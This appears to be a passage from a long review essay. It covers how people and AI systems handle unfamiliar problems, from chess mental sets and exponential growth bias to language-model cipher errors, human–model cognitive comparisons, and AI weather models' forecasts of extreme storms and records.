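An eye-tracking study suggests why they missed it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded where players looked while they searched. The players said that they had found the smothered mate and were now looking for something quicker. Their eyes, however, kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. In Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, the same researchers argue that a first idea directs attention towards whatever fits it, so that people sincerely believe they are considering alternatives when they are not. ("Einstellung" is the German word Luchins used for a mental set, or readiness to respond in one way.)

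The effect depends on the first idea being good enough. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tracked players' eyes. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, they tested 17 novices and 17 experts. When the familiar move was helpful but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it throughout. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

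Greater expertise made players less prone to the effect, which counts against a simple claim that experience makes people rigid. Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players had also met the rarer pattern often enough to recall it in the few seconds they spent checking. If so, wider experience protected them. But this protection had limits. In a third experiment, twelve specialists in one line of play had to return to a plan they had just correctly rejected in a similar position. Four of the five grandmasters managed it, and none of the seven other players did.

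Changing the rules of a game is a harder test, because some of what experts know becomes false. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment by Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg in which people played bridge against a computer under altered rules. The experts still beat the novices, but changes to the game's deeper structure gave the experts more trouble than the novices. Changes to how the game looked affected the novices more.

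### Straight lines that rise

Function-learning experiments test extrapolation more directly. People see one number, such as the dose of an imaginary drug, and guess a second, such as the size of its effect. Researchers then tell them the right answer and give them another pair to try. Once people have learned how the two numbers are related, the researchers test them on new numbers, some within the range already shown and some beyond it.

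*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings from this research, which goes back to the 1960s. People learn rising straight lines more easily than falling ones or rising curves. Relations that change direction are harder to learn, especially cyclic ones. People interpolate more accurately than they extrapolate, and sometimes do as well on new numbers within the training range as on the numbers they trained with. When they extrapolate a straight line, they tend to guess too low, and their guesses drift towards a line through zero.

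Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky demonstrated this preference in 2007 with chains of nine people. The first person in each chain learned a relation and made predictions, and each later person learned from the previous person's predictions. Some chains started with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Most ended up with a rising straight line, because each learner had shifted the answers slightly towards what seemed natural.

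People can stop predicting a straight line when the data clearly follow another pattern. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) suggest in *The Human Kernel* that people in earlier experiments predicted straight lines partly because the data were so noisy. The researchers showed people noiseless curves that had no simple formula and asked them to continue each one. Twenty people continued six such curves, the last of which repeated the first. On the repeat, their predictions were more confident and they had a better idea of how widely the curve tended to swing. Another 40 people saw a sawtooth pattern, and some of them continued the teeth sensibly, while a flexible statistical model's predictions soon returned to a flat average.

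Jagadish and colleagues think the preference for rising lines reflects everyday life, where most relations of this kind rise in roughly straight lines. They had a language model write about 10,000 realistic prediction problems, such as estimating weight from calories eaten, and about three quarters were linear. A network trained on those problems reproduced the main human results. Because the language model learned from human writing, its problems may contain the same preference, although the researchers also compared them with real data sets.

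### Growth that multiplies

A preference for straight lines causes the largest errors when a quantity grows exponentially. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. About two thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of that. Adding the last year's rise of 93 points for each of the five years would give 613.

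People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported in 1978 that people did no better when they saw more points from the series, so the bias is not due to a shortage of data. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle about algae that double in area every day and cover a whole pond after 60 days. The algae cover half the pond on day 59 and less than 1% of it on day 53.

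The coronavirus pandemic made the bias a practical problem. If 1,000 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, 32,000 are infected after 15 days. Someone who sees the first 1,000 extra cases and expects another 1,000 every three days will predict 6,000. In *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, a survey in Germany, 39% of the young people strongly underestimated the number of cases in a similar example.

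Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people saw the spread of the virus as linear, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for social distancing. Supporting a measure in a survey is easier than following it, though. Also, no epidemic keeps doubling forever, so a forecaster who has learned to extend the exponential curve will eventually overestimate the spread.

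### When people give the past too little weight

So far people have relied too heavily on what usually happens. Other experiments show them almost ignoring it.

In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 professionals. One group heard that 30 of the professionals were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and the other group heard the reverse. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One described a careful, ambitious man who took no interest in politics and enjoyed carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

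The average estimates in the two groups were 50% and 55%, but they should have been much further apart. Changing the base rate from 30% to 70% multiplies the odds by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, however informative the description is, so someone who would say 50% in the first group should say about 84% in the second. People knew how to use the base rate, because they gave the right figure when they had no description. But when the description gave no clue to the man's profession, both groups typically said 50%.

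Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and its size depends on how the problem is presented. Gerd Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank found in 1988 that people paid more attention to the base rate when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves and could see that the draw was random.

The experiment with engineers and lawyers complicates the idea that people predict from past frequencies. People judged how well the man matched their stereotype of an engineer and gave little weight to how many engineers there were. Past experience influenced their answers through that stereotype.

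People's choices can also depart from actual frequencies when an event is rare. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues (2004) offered people choices such as a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Some participants read the odds, while others learned them by pressing buttons that drew sample outcomes, for as long as they liked, before making one real choice. Of those who learned by sampling, 72% took this gamble, compared with 36% of those who read the odds.

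Part of the reason is that people took few samples, typically about seven from each option. An event with a 10% chance on each draw has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of not appearing in seven draws, so many participants never saw the large loss. Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws influenced people more than earlier ones. A person who learns only from experience may therefore treat a rare disaster as if it could not happen, even when the process has not changed. A written description can prevent this, but it sometimes makes people worry too much about the rare event.

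People's expectations may not match their experience, even when they have plenty of it. In an online experiment, 68 adults pressed a key with one of four fingers and then identified the shape that appeared. The chance that a given finger would produce a given shape varied from 2% to 71%. After 400 trials, the participants rated how often each pairing had occurred. Their ratings rose only weakly with the true frequencies, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation increase in frequency.

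People identified a shape faster if it was actually more frequent and if they rated it as more frequent, and each measure separately helped to predict their speed. The best statistical model of their accuracy used only the ratings. Two further experiments, with 35 people each, used tones that predicted the tilt of a striped pattern and produced broadly the same result. Ratings made after a response do not measure expectation alone, because someone who has just misread a pattern might call it surprising for that reason. Still, a researcher who knows exactly how often a person has seen each pattern cannot assume that the person expects it that often.

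### How quickly people recover

In laboratory tasks, researchers can control what people have experienced beforehand, which is rarely possible elsewhere. Random assignment in the water-jar study clearly shows that practice caused the loss of flexibility. Such tasks are much less useful for estimating how often habits mislead people in ordinary life, because the researchers chose problems on which the habit would fail. Participants also tend to be students, and they encounter the change within minutes of learning the rule.

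Under these conditions, people often recover quickly when they can see that something has changed. In the card experiment, students who had not yet seen any cards needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card. After one earlier trick card they needed 230, and after two or three they needed 84. (Most of these figures are above the overall figure of 114 milliseconds, so Bruner and Postman probably averaged them differently.) Seeing normal cards first did not help, which suggests that students had begun to expect trick cards rather than just getting used to the flashes. Bruner and Postman admit that their design could not fully separate these explanations.

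Students recovered less completely with the water jars. Before the problem that the long method could not solve, 24 of Crooks and McNeil's 81 students used the shortcut on both problems that allowed it. Afterwards, 44 did. But in the group with 40 practice problems, most students either never stopped using the long method or went back to it at least once.

Attempts to weaken the habit had mixed results. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the shortcut, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). But Luchins and Edith Luchins described most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the habit as ineffective in a 1950 paper, the opening of which Psychology Software Tools reproduces. They also tried giving people real jars and liquid, which Shulman reports did little good. Time pressure made the habit stronger.

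*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that a brief educational message in Germany reduced people's bias in judging exponential growth and so could increase support for social distancing. This is in line with earlier findings by Lammers and colleagues.

An old expectation may slow down even experts who recover from it. Once the smothered mate was impossible, all the chess players found the three-move win, but it took an average of 78 seconds for those who had seen the earlier position and 37 for equally strong players who had not. Those who had seen the earlier position at least had a reason to look again, because the familiar solution no longer worked. In the original position it still won the game, so they would have had no sign from the board that they had missed a better one.

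## The same tasks given to people and to AI models

The chess players overlooked a shorter win because a familiar one came to mind first. Researchers can test whether AI models make the same kind of mistake by giving people and models the same problems and comparing their errors. The comparison needs care because a person and a model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

### Likely answers come more easily

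Most of these studies borrow a test from psychology. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that tests designed for people tend to reveal what models have in common with people and miss weaknesses specific to models. They started from the fact that language models learn to predict text, and asked where this would cause problems. They compare these problems to back pain, which people get partly because they walk upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs.

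One of the eleven tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The right answer depends only on the letters, not on what people usually write. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. When reversing the order of a list of words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

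Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the code, and the second is how likely that answer is as a piece of text. If a program applies the cipher perfectly, only the correct answer fits, and the second factor makes no difference. If a network applies it slightly unreliably, wrong answers can also fit to some degree. If a rare correct word fits the letters 20 times as well as a common wrong one, but the common word is 100 times as likely in that sentence, the network will favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. Someone who glimpses a red six of spades and reports a heart may be combining fit and likelihood in the same way.

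Models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones that were no harder. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that people use rot-13 on forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 handled a shift of 13 well but a shift of 12 badly. It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but had trouble with a similar formula that has no everyday use.

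McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected errors, and they asked for answers without any working. They claim only that unlikely answers are harder for models, not that models can't produce them. They tested five language models and no people, so the contrast with people rests on their view that people find such tasks straightforward.

Letting a model work through a problem first reduces the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons step by step before it answers. The model formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%), though it used far more tokens. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It was also better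 at sorting words beginning with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

These scores are out of date. Sweigart (April 2026) reported in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* that even the fast versions of current chatbots, which do little reasoning, could read a message in rot-13. But the test used only one ordinary English message in the most common cipher, the combination that McCoy and colleagues would expect to be easiest. A list of unrelated words encoded with a shift of 12 would have been a better test.

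A newer paper, *Adam's Law* (2026), reports that models still do better at mathematics and translation when the question uses more common wording. The paper's hypothesis is that models have had more practice with such text in training.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined cases in which fairly small models gave a wrong answer although the right one could be read from their internal state. In Qwen3 models, 75–85% of these wrong answers were ones the model tended to favour over the right answer whatever the context. Cancelling the part of the internal state that tracks how common a word is corrected at most 5.4% of the failures in any model, so the failures came mostly from weak support for the right answer, not just from competition with a more common word.

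A larger model may fail less often on rare material because it has room to learn it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different sizes on an artificial mixture of tasks. The small networks used their neurons for tasks that were frequent or simple. Only sufficiently large networks learned tasks that made up 0.25% of the training data, according to The Decoder's *researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*. Huang and colleagues argue that a small network would miss some of the rare tasks even with unlimited data. A model that fails on something rare may therefore be too small to have learned it, and a larger model may not fail.

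### Conclusions that sound true

People also reason worse when an answer is believable. For example, someone might argue that all dogs are animals and some animals live in houses, so some dogs live in houses. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would show that some whales live in houses. Psychologists have long known that people accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, and reject valid ones more readily when they don't. They call this a content effect, because the content of an argument influences a judgement that should depend only on its form.

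Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2022 that language models had the same weakness. Besides arguments like the one about dogs, they used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. When asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule, most people choose A, or A and 4. The correct answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult and they must decide whose age or drink to check. The language models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

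Believing a plausible conclusion is often reasonable in everyday life, where we care more about whether it is true than whether it follows from two given sentences. A language model also tends to assign high probability to a true and familiar conclusion. It could therefore prefer such a conclusion because of its information about things like dogs and houses or because it continues text in the usual way, and we can't tell which from its score on these puzzles.

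Some human-like mistakes have become rarer as models improved, but others persist. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that intuitive errors had appeared in large language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, many of which needed only elementary mathematics. Models that reasoned step by step generally did better on the latter. The study had no human comparison group, but people would presumably make mistakes on these problems too, since counterintuitive problems are ones that mislead people's intuition.

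In at least one case, models have probably copied a mistake from people. Blakeley McShane, David Gal and Adam Duhachek gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a description of an imaginary trial in which cancer patients in one group lived for an average of 8.2 months and those in another for 7.5. The researchers varied only the p-value, which scientists use to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant", though 0.049 and 0.051 are almost identical evidence. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) reports that the models nearly always said the first group had lived longer when the p-value was 0.049, but much less often when it was 0.051.

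Academic researchers had answered the same questions in much the same way. McShane expected this result because models learn from human text, in which the mistake is common. Quoting a warning about it from the American Statistical Association did not stop the models from making it, and a newer ChatGPT model that reasoned step by step treated 0.05 as an even sharper cutoff. Models and scientists both learned this bad rule from the same literature, so their shared error is not a good reason to conclude that they share a limit on dealing with novelty.

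### Familiar things with one part changed

Changing a familiar problem slightly can show whether a person or model is recalling a learned answer or using a general method. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and university students puzzles such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to?" The usual answer is "i j k m". GPT-3 did as well as the students or better, without any training on the task.

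Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models similar puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, printed above each question. People still did well, but the models did much worse. The Communications of the ACM column has a mild version of this test, in which "b" and "u" are swapped. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill depended on the ordinary alphabet and was less general than the students'.

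Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the scrambled version also tests counting. To find the letter two places after "x" in an unfamiliar list, a solver has to keep track of positions, something language models of the time did badly. When the three researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it solved the scrambled puzzles about as well as people.

The reply makes a good case that GPT-4 could recognise the relation between the strings. It doesn't restore the original finding that models matched people, because people solved the problems without a computer. The dispute also fits what McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers. A model that counts unreliably will often still be right in the ordinary alphabet, because the correct answer is a familiar sequence of letters, but in a scrambled alphabet the familiar sequence is wrong.

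Besides the optical illusions, Vo and colleagues used altered pictures that work in a similar way: animals with an extra leg and a three-striped sports logo with a fourth stripe. The models they tested in 2025 averaged about 17% accuracy on counting questions of this kind. A year later, the models in *CounterCount* got about half of the altered pictures right, but the two sets of pictures differ, so the higher score may not reflect progress.

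François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles require the solver to find a rule they have not met before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the original version, and 88% with far more computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder version called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People solved about 60% of its puzzles on average, while models of the time solved fewer than 10%. By February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 could solve about 85% of them.

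The average person had therefore lost the lead within a year. This is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat answers they have seen. But developers can train a model on many similar puzzles, and a puzzle that is new to a person may then be routine for the model.

### Rules extended too far, or not far enough

In the experiments so far, models mostly erred by staying close to what is familiar, but in a "number game" they went beyond the examples more readily than people did. Participants were told that a hidden program had produced 15, 39 and 35, and were asked whether it was likely to produce 41. 18% of people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered ten times and said yes every time, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

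The comparison comes from *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 258 psychology experiments that both people and models can take. Neither answer to the number game is wrong. People seemed to consider two patterns at once, odd numbers and numbers in the teens and thirties, and 41 fits only one of them. The models adopted the first simple rule that covered the examples. Only 11 people answered this question, so 18% is two people. Wu and colleagues chose the question as an extreme case of disagreement.

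The second example is a question about a picture of an object under a cloth. Of 29 people, 97% recognised that it was a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table in all ten attempts and Claude in nine of ten, because they mistook the cloth's outline for the object's. In a third example, a man who has bought a laptop says, "It cost $51." People treated the figure as imprecise and spread their estimates over prices from $50 to $1,001. They gave exactly $51 a probability of only about 19%, while Gemini gave it 100%.

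Across the whole collection, Wu and colleagues measured how well each of 50 models' average answers matched people's. A score of 1 means the model's averages rise and fall exactly in line with people's, and 0 means no relation. The best model scored 0.59 on text experiments, 0.58 on picture experiments and 0.43 on video experiments. When the researchers compared one half of the human participants with the other, the scores were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. Larger models matched people better, but progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics and coding.

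On the 11 experiments with accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference small enough to be chance, so the gap does not seem to come from models having become better than people. Models also vary less than a crowd of people. When Claude answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had a tenth of the spread of human answers. Asking one model ten times may therefore produce the same opinion ten times and miss a less obvious possibility that someone in a group of people who disagree would have considered.

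People generalized more readily than models in an experiment with a made-up verb. If you read "It blorked that", you can say "That was blorked by it", even though you probably don't know what blorking is. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) tested whether turning an active sentence into a passive one this way depends on having a meaning in mind. People dragged nouns into the gaps in active sentences such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___", and received feedback until they got at least 90% right. In one experiment, the things that blorked were white and the things they blorked were red, a pattern that fits no known English verb. Participants then placed the nouns in passive sentences without feedback.

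The 40 people included in the analysis showed no reliable difference in accuracy between active and passive sentences. All the language models, which had trained on the same active sentences, did worse on the passive ones. They also did worse on the passive when buildings blorked vehicles, a pattern that fits a few uncommon verbs such as "house" and "shelter". When people blorked drinks, which made the verb resemble "drink" or "sip", some models handled the passive well. Wilson and Frank conclude that models use a new word in a new structure by treating it like a familiar word with a similar meaning, while people can also rely on grammar alone.

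The largest of these models had 2.8 billion adjustable values, far fewer than leading systems have, so the result may not apply to those systems. Wilson and Frank also excluded people who never learned the verb in active sentences, 14 of 56 in the first experiment and 18 of 62 in the second. That is reasonable for studying how people use a verb they have learned, but it leaves out the people who had the most trouble learning the pattern.

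Other tests with invented languages have given mixed results. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that language models did worse than simple statistical baselines on randomly generated languages. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that models do form abstract rules. One of its invented languages puts the verb last and marks the past tense with "-qw". To check whether a model could have copied its answers, the researchers searched eight collections of training text for the most likely continuations based on those texts. The paper reports that models form abstractions through meaning, which fits Wilson and Frank's account of how models generalise, but it differs from them on how far models can generalise this way.

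A model that relies on related meanings can rate an impossible sentence as more probable than one that is only odd. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to pairs of sentences. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket either from an explorer, which is strange but possible, or from a brake, which is impossible but more closely related to cars. On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

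People can usually tell whether an unfamiliar use of an object makes sense. In a study from 2000 that Michaelov and colleagues describe, people judged that a sweater filled with leaves was a more sensible substitute for a pillow than one filled with water. But related words also affect people as they read. In another study, people read about a visit to an art museum that involved waiting in a long ___. They were no more likely to suggest "painting" than "toothbrush" as the missing word, but their minds were readier for "painting" as they read.

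Michaelov and colleagues tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) object to judging such models by whether they are correct, because they were not trained to be correct. A model could give a sentence about a car and a brake a higher probability without "believing" it. Michaelov and colleagues' experiment shows that the tested models' predictions do not reliably separate possible events from impossible ones, but a chatbot asked directly whether a brake can write a parking ticket might well answer correctly.

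### Why the same error need not have the same cause

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the work on ciphers as explaining behaviour in terms of the problem a system has to solve. Such an explanation can apply to both people and models, because any system that has to guess from unclear evidence does well to favour what is common, and will then make mistakes when the answer is uncommon. It does not describe the steps by which a brain or a network arrives at its guess.

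Even language models seem to differ in those steps. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) tracked next-word probabilities through the layers of three models. In all three, the words that people most often supplied were already more probable than the alternatives in the first layer. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities changed sharply at the last layer, while in Pythia they rose gradually across the layers.

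Whether larger models seem more human-like than smaller ones can also depend on what the researcher measures. When people complete the sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", the share who choose a given word is its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that larger models match these shares better than smaller ones, though not necessarily well. However, smaller models better predict how long people spend reading each word.

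People and models can also get equal scores with different strategies. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time and each of the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some blocked in each round, and then has to identify the 90% button. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, each succeeded in about 61% of games. Perfect play would succeed in 67.8%.

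Guiomar and colleagues separated losses caused by pressing uninformative buttons from losses caused by drawing the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing evidence. Longer reasoning reduced losses from bad conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but losses from bad button choices by only 3.0. A test that supplies the evidence, as most exams do, would not have revealed the models' weakness in choosing it.

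Researchers can look for a hidden difference between people and a model by changing a question so that two explanations predict different answers. An earlier study had found a near-perfect correlation of 0.95 between people's moral ratings of 464 situations and those of GPT-3.5. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a word or two in 30 of those situations. A model that responds to meaning should change its ratings as people do, while one that responds mainly to wording should hardly change them.

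In one situation, a person cuts off an old man's beard "to shame him". People rated this −2.94 on average, where negative numbers mean immoral, and GPT-4o mini rated it −3.90. When the researchers changed "shame" to "shave", people's average rose to 0.48, since there is nothing wrong with giving someone a shave, but the model's rating barely changed, at −3.82. In another pair, a person closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in, and the second version replaces the neighbour with an elderly mosquito. People's average rose from −2.36 for the neighbour to 1.22 for the mosquito, while the model's rating went from −3.47 to −3.28.

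## Models trained with part of the record left out

Outsiders usually can't tell how unfamiliar a question is to a commercial model, because companies seldom publish their training data. Waiting for something new to happen doesn't solve this. If a model fails to predict a record-breaking storm, its data may have contained nothing similar, or the storm may have been hard for anyone to predict.

Researchers can test whether a gap in the training data, rather than something else, causes a model to fail. They train copies of the same model on data with and without one kind of event, then test all the copies on that event. If only the copies trained without it fail, the gap caused the failure.

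### A weather model with no strong hurricanes to learn from

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on hurricanes. A grey swan is a physically possible event so rare that the record contains no example. They used FourCastNet, a neural network from NVIDIA that predicts the state of the world's atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point extends the forecast to several days. The network learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

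Hurricanes and typhoons are tropical cyclones, which forecasters rank from Category 1 to Category 5. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre, so the researchers used that pressure, in hectopascals (hPa), to measure strength. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa, and the storms they counted as Category 5 had central pressures below 970 hPa. They trained the network on five versions of the record from 1979 to 2015.

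| Left out of the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About as good as with all the data |
| All tropical storms of roughly Category 3–5, also a quarter of the data | Storms stopped strengthening at around 980 hPa |
| The same storms, but only in the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms became strong, though less accurately than with all the data |
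| The same storms, but only in the Western Pacific | Pacific storms became strong, though less accurately than with all the data |

They trained five networks for each version, 25 in all, starting each from different random values. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, and its central pressure fell to about 960 hPa. Networks whose training data included strong storms predicted this intensification about a day late, but almost all their forecasts fell below 970 hPa. When strong storms were left out of training, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and the predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days, an error of about 20 hPa or more.

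The same thing happened with the other storms. If a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the network strengthened it reasonably well for about a day. As the pressure approached 988 hPa, the lowest tropical value in its training data, the strengthening almost stopped. If a forecast began with the storm below 988 hPa, the network weakened it towards pressures in its training data. None of the forecasts reached the lowest pressure that actually occurred. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was breaking down.

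Ordinary tests did not reveal this failure. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well. A general lack of data wasn't the cause, since the networks trained with a random quarter of the record removed had just as little. Like the straight line in the shop example, the networks trained without strong storms passed the usual checks for overfitting but failed outside the range of their data.

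The networks were still trained on many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but not on very low pressure combined with the other features of a tropical storm. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, and its lowest pressures come with very strong winds. Storms at higher latitudes instead grow out of contrasts between warm and cold air, and their winds can be light even when the pressure is very low.

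Training on strong storms helped even when they came from another ocean. Networks trained without strong Pacific storms predicted that all 13 Pacific test storms would strengthen, and for 3 of them did about as well as networks trained on all the data. The Atlantic results were similar. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because a network can infer location from its input and could have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places.

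They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. In a tropical cyclone, the pressure difference pushes air towards the centre, while the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation have an outward effect. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere these nearly balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this law whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. The fully trained networks therefore predicted strong storms fairly well without reproducing a basic relationship that holds in them. Sun and colleagues doubt that building the law into the network would be enough for it to predict unseen storms.

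Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, partly because it takes relatively little computing to train. Even so, each of the 25 networks took about a week on four specialised chips. In an article for SIAM News, they explain that such experiments are uncommon because developers usually devote their computing time to improving forecasts. They expect newer models to have the same weakness, but they tested only FourCastNet.

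### Newer models and broken records

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested three newer AI weather models on record-breaking events without removing anything from the training data. They compared the models with a leading physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models underestimated both how often places would break their records for heat, cold and wind and by how much they would break them. The errors grew with the size of the new record, and the researchers concluded that AI models have a built-in difficulty extrapolating.

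*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion. The three models each give a single forecast, which training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that tomorrow's temperature will be 36°C and a 10% chance that it will be 42°C, which would be a record. The average is 36.6°C. If the record happens, this forecast is 5.4 degrees too low, even though it was based on the correct probabilities. Anyone who looks only at record-breaking days will therefore find such forecasts too low.

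A fairer test uses models that produce many possible forecasts, which together give the probability of each outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such AI models with the European Centre's physics-based equivalent, using temperatures and winds over land in 2022. They scored the part of each forecast that lay beyond the local record since 1979, using a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Two days ahead, the AI models scored 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. For wind, three of the four scored 16–19% better, and the fourth, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse. The advantages shrank for forecasts further ahead.

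For heat far beyond the old record, the AI models' advantage grew to 55–62%, but only 28 cases of such heat occurred, some probably in the same heatwave. Most of the advantage came from days without such heat, because the physics-based model predicted it more than eight times as often as it happened. On the 28 cases, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based model.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, looked at heat in the same year and counted the records that were hotter than any of a model's forecasts. The physics-based model missed 39–45% of records in this way, and WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based model's figure to 9–16%, although the AI models still had better overall scores for extreme heat. The two studies also used different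 reconstructions of the actual weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that this choice alone could reverse the ranking of older models on temperature.

Even the older single-forecast models may contain more information about records than their raw predictions show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to each model's forecasts before comparing them. After correction, GraphCast, one of the models Zhang and colleagues had tested, beat the physics-based forecast for every kind of record considered. But the correction was the best possible one for the test data, so a forecaster could not count on doing as well with future records.

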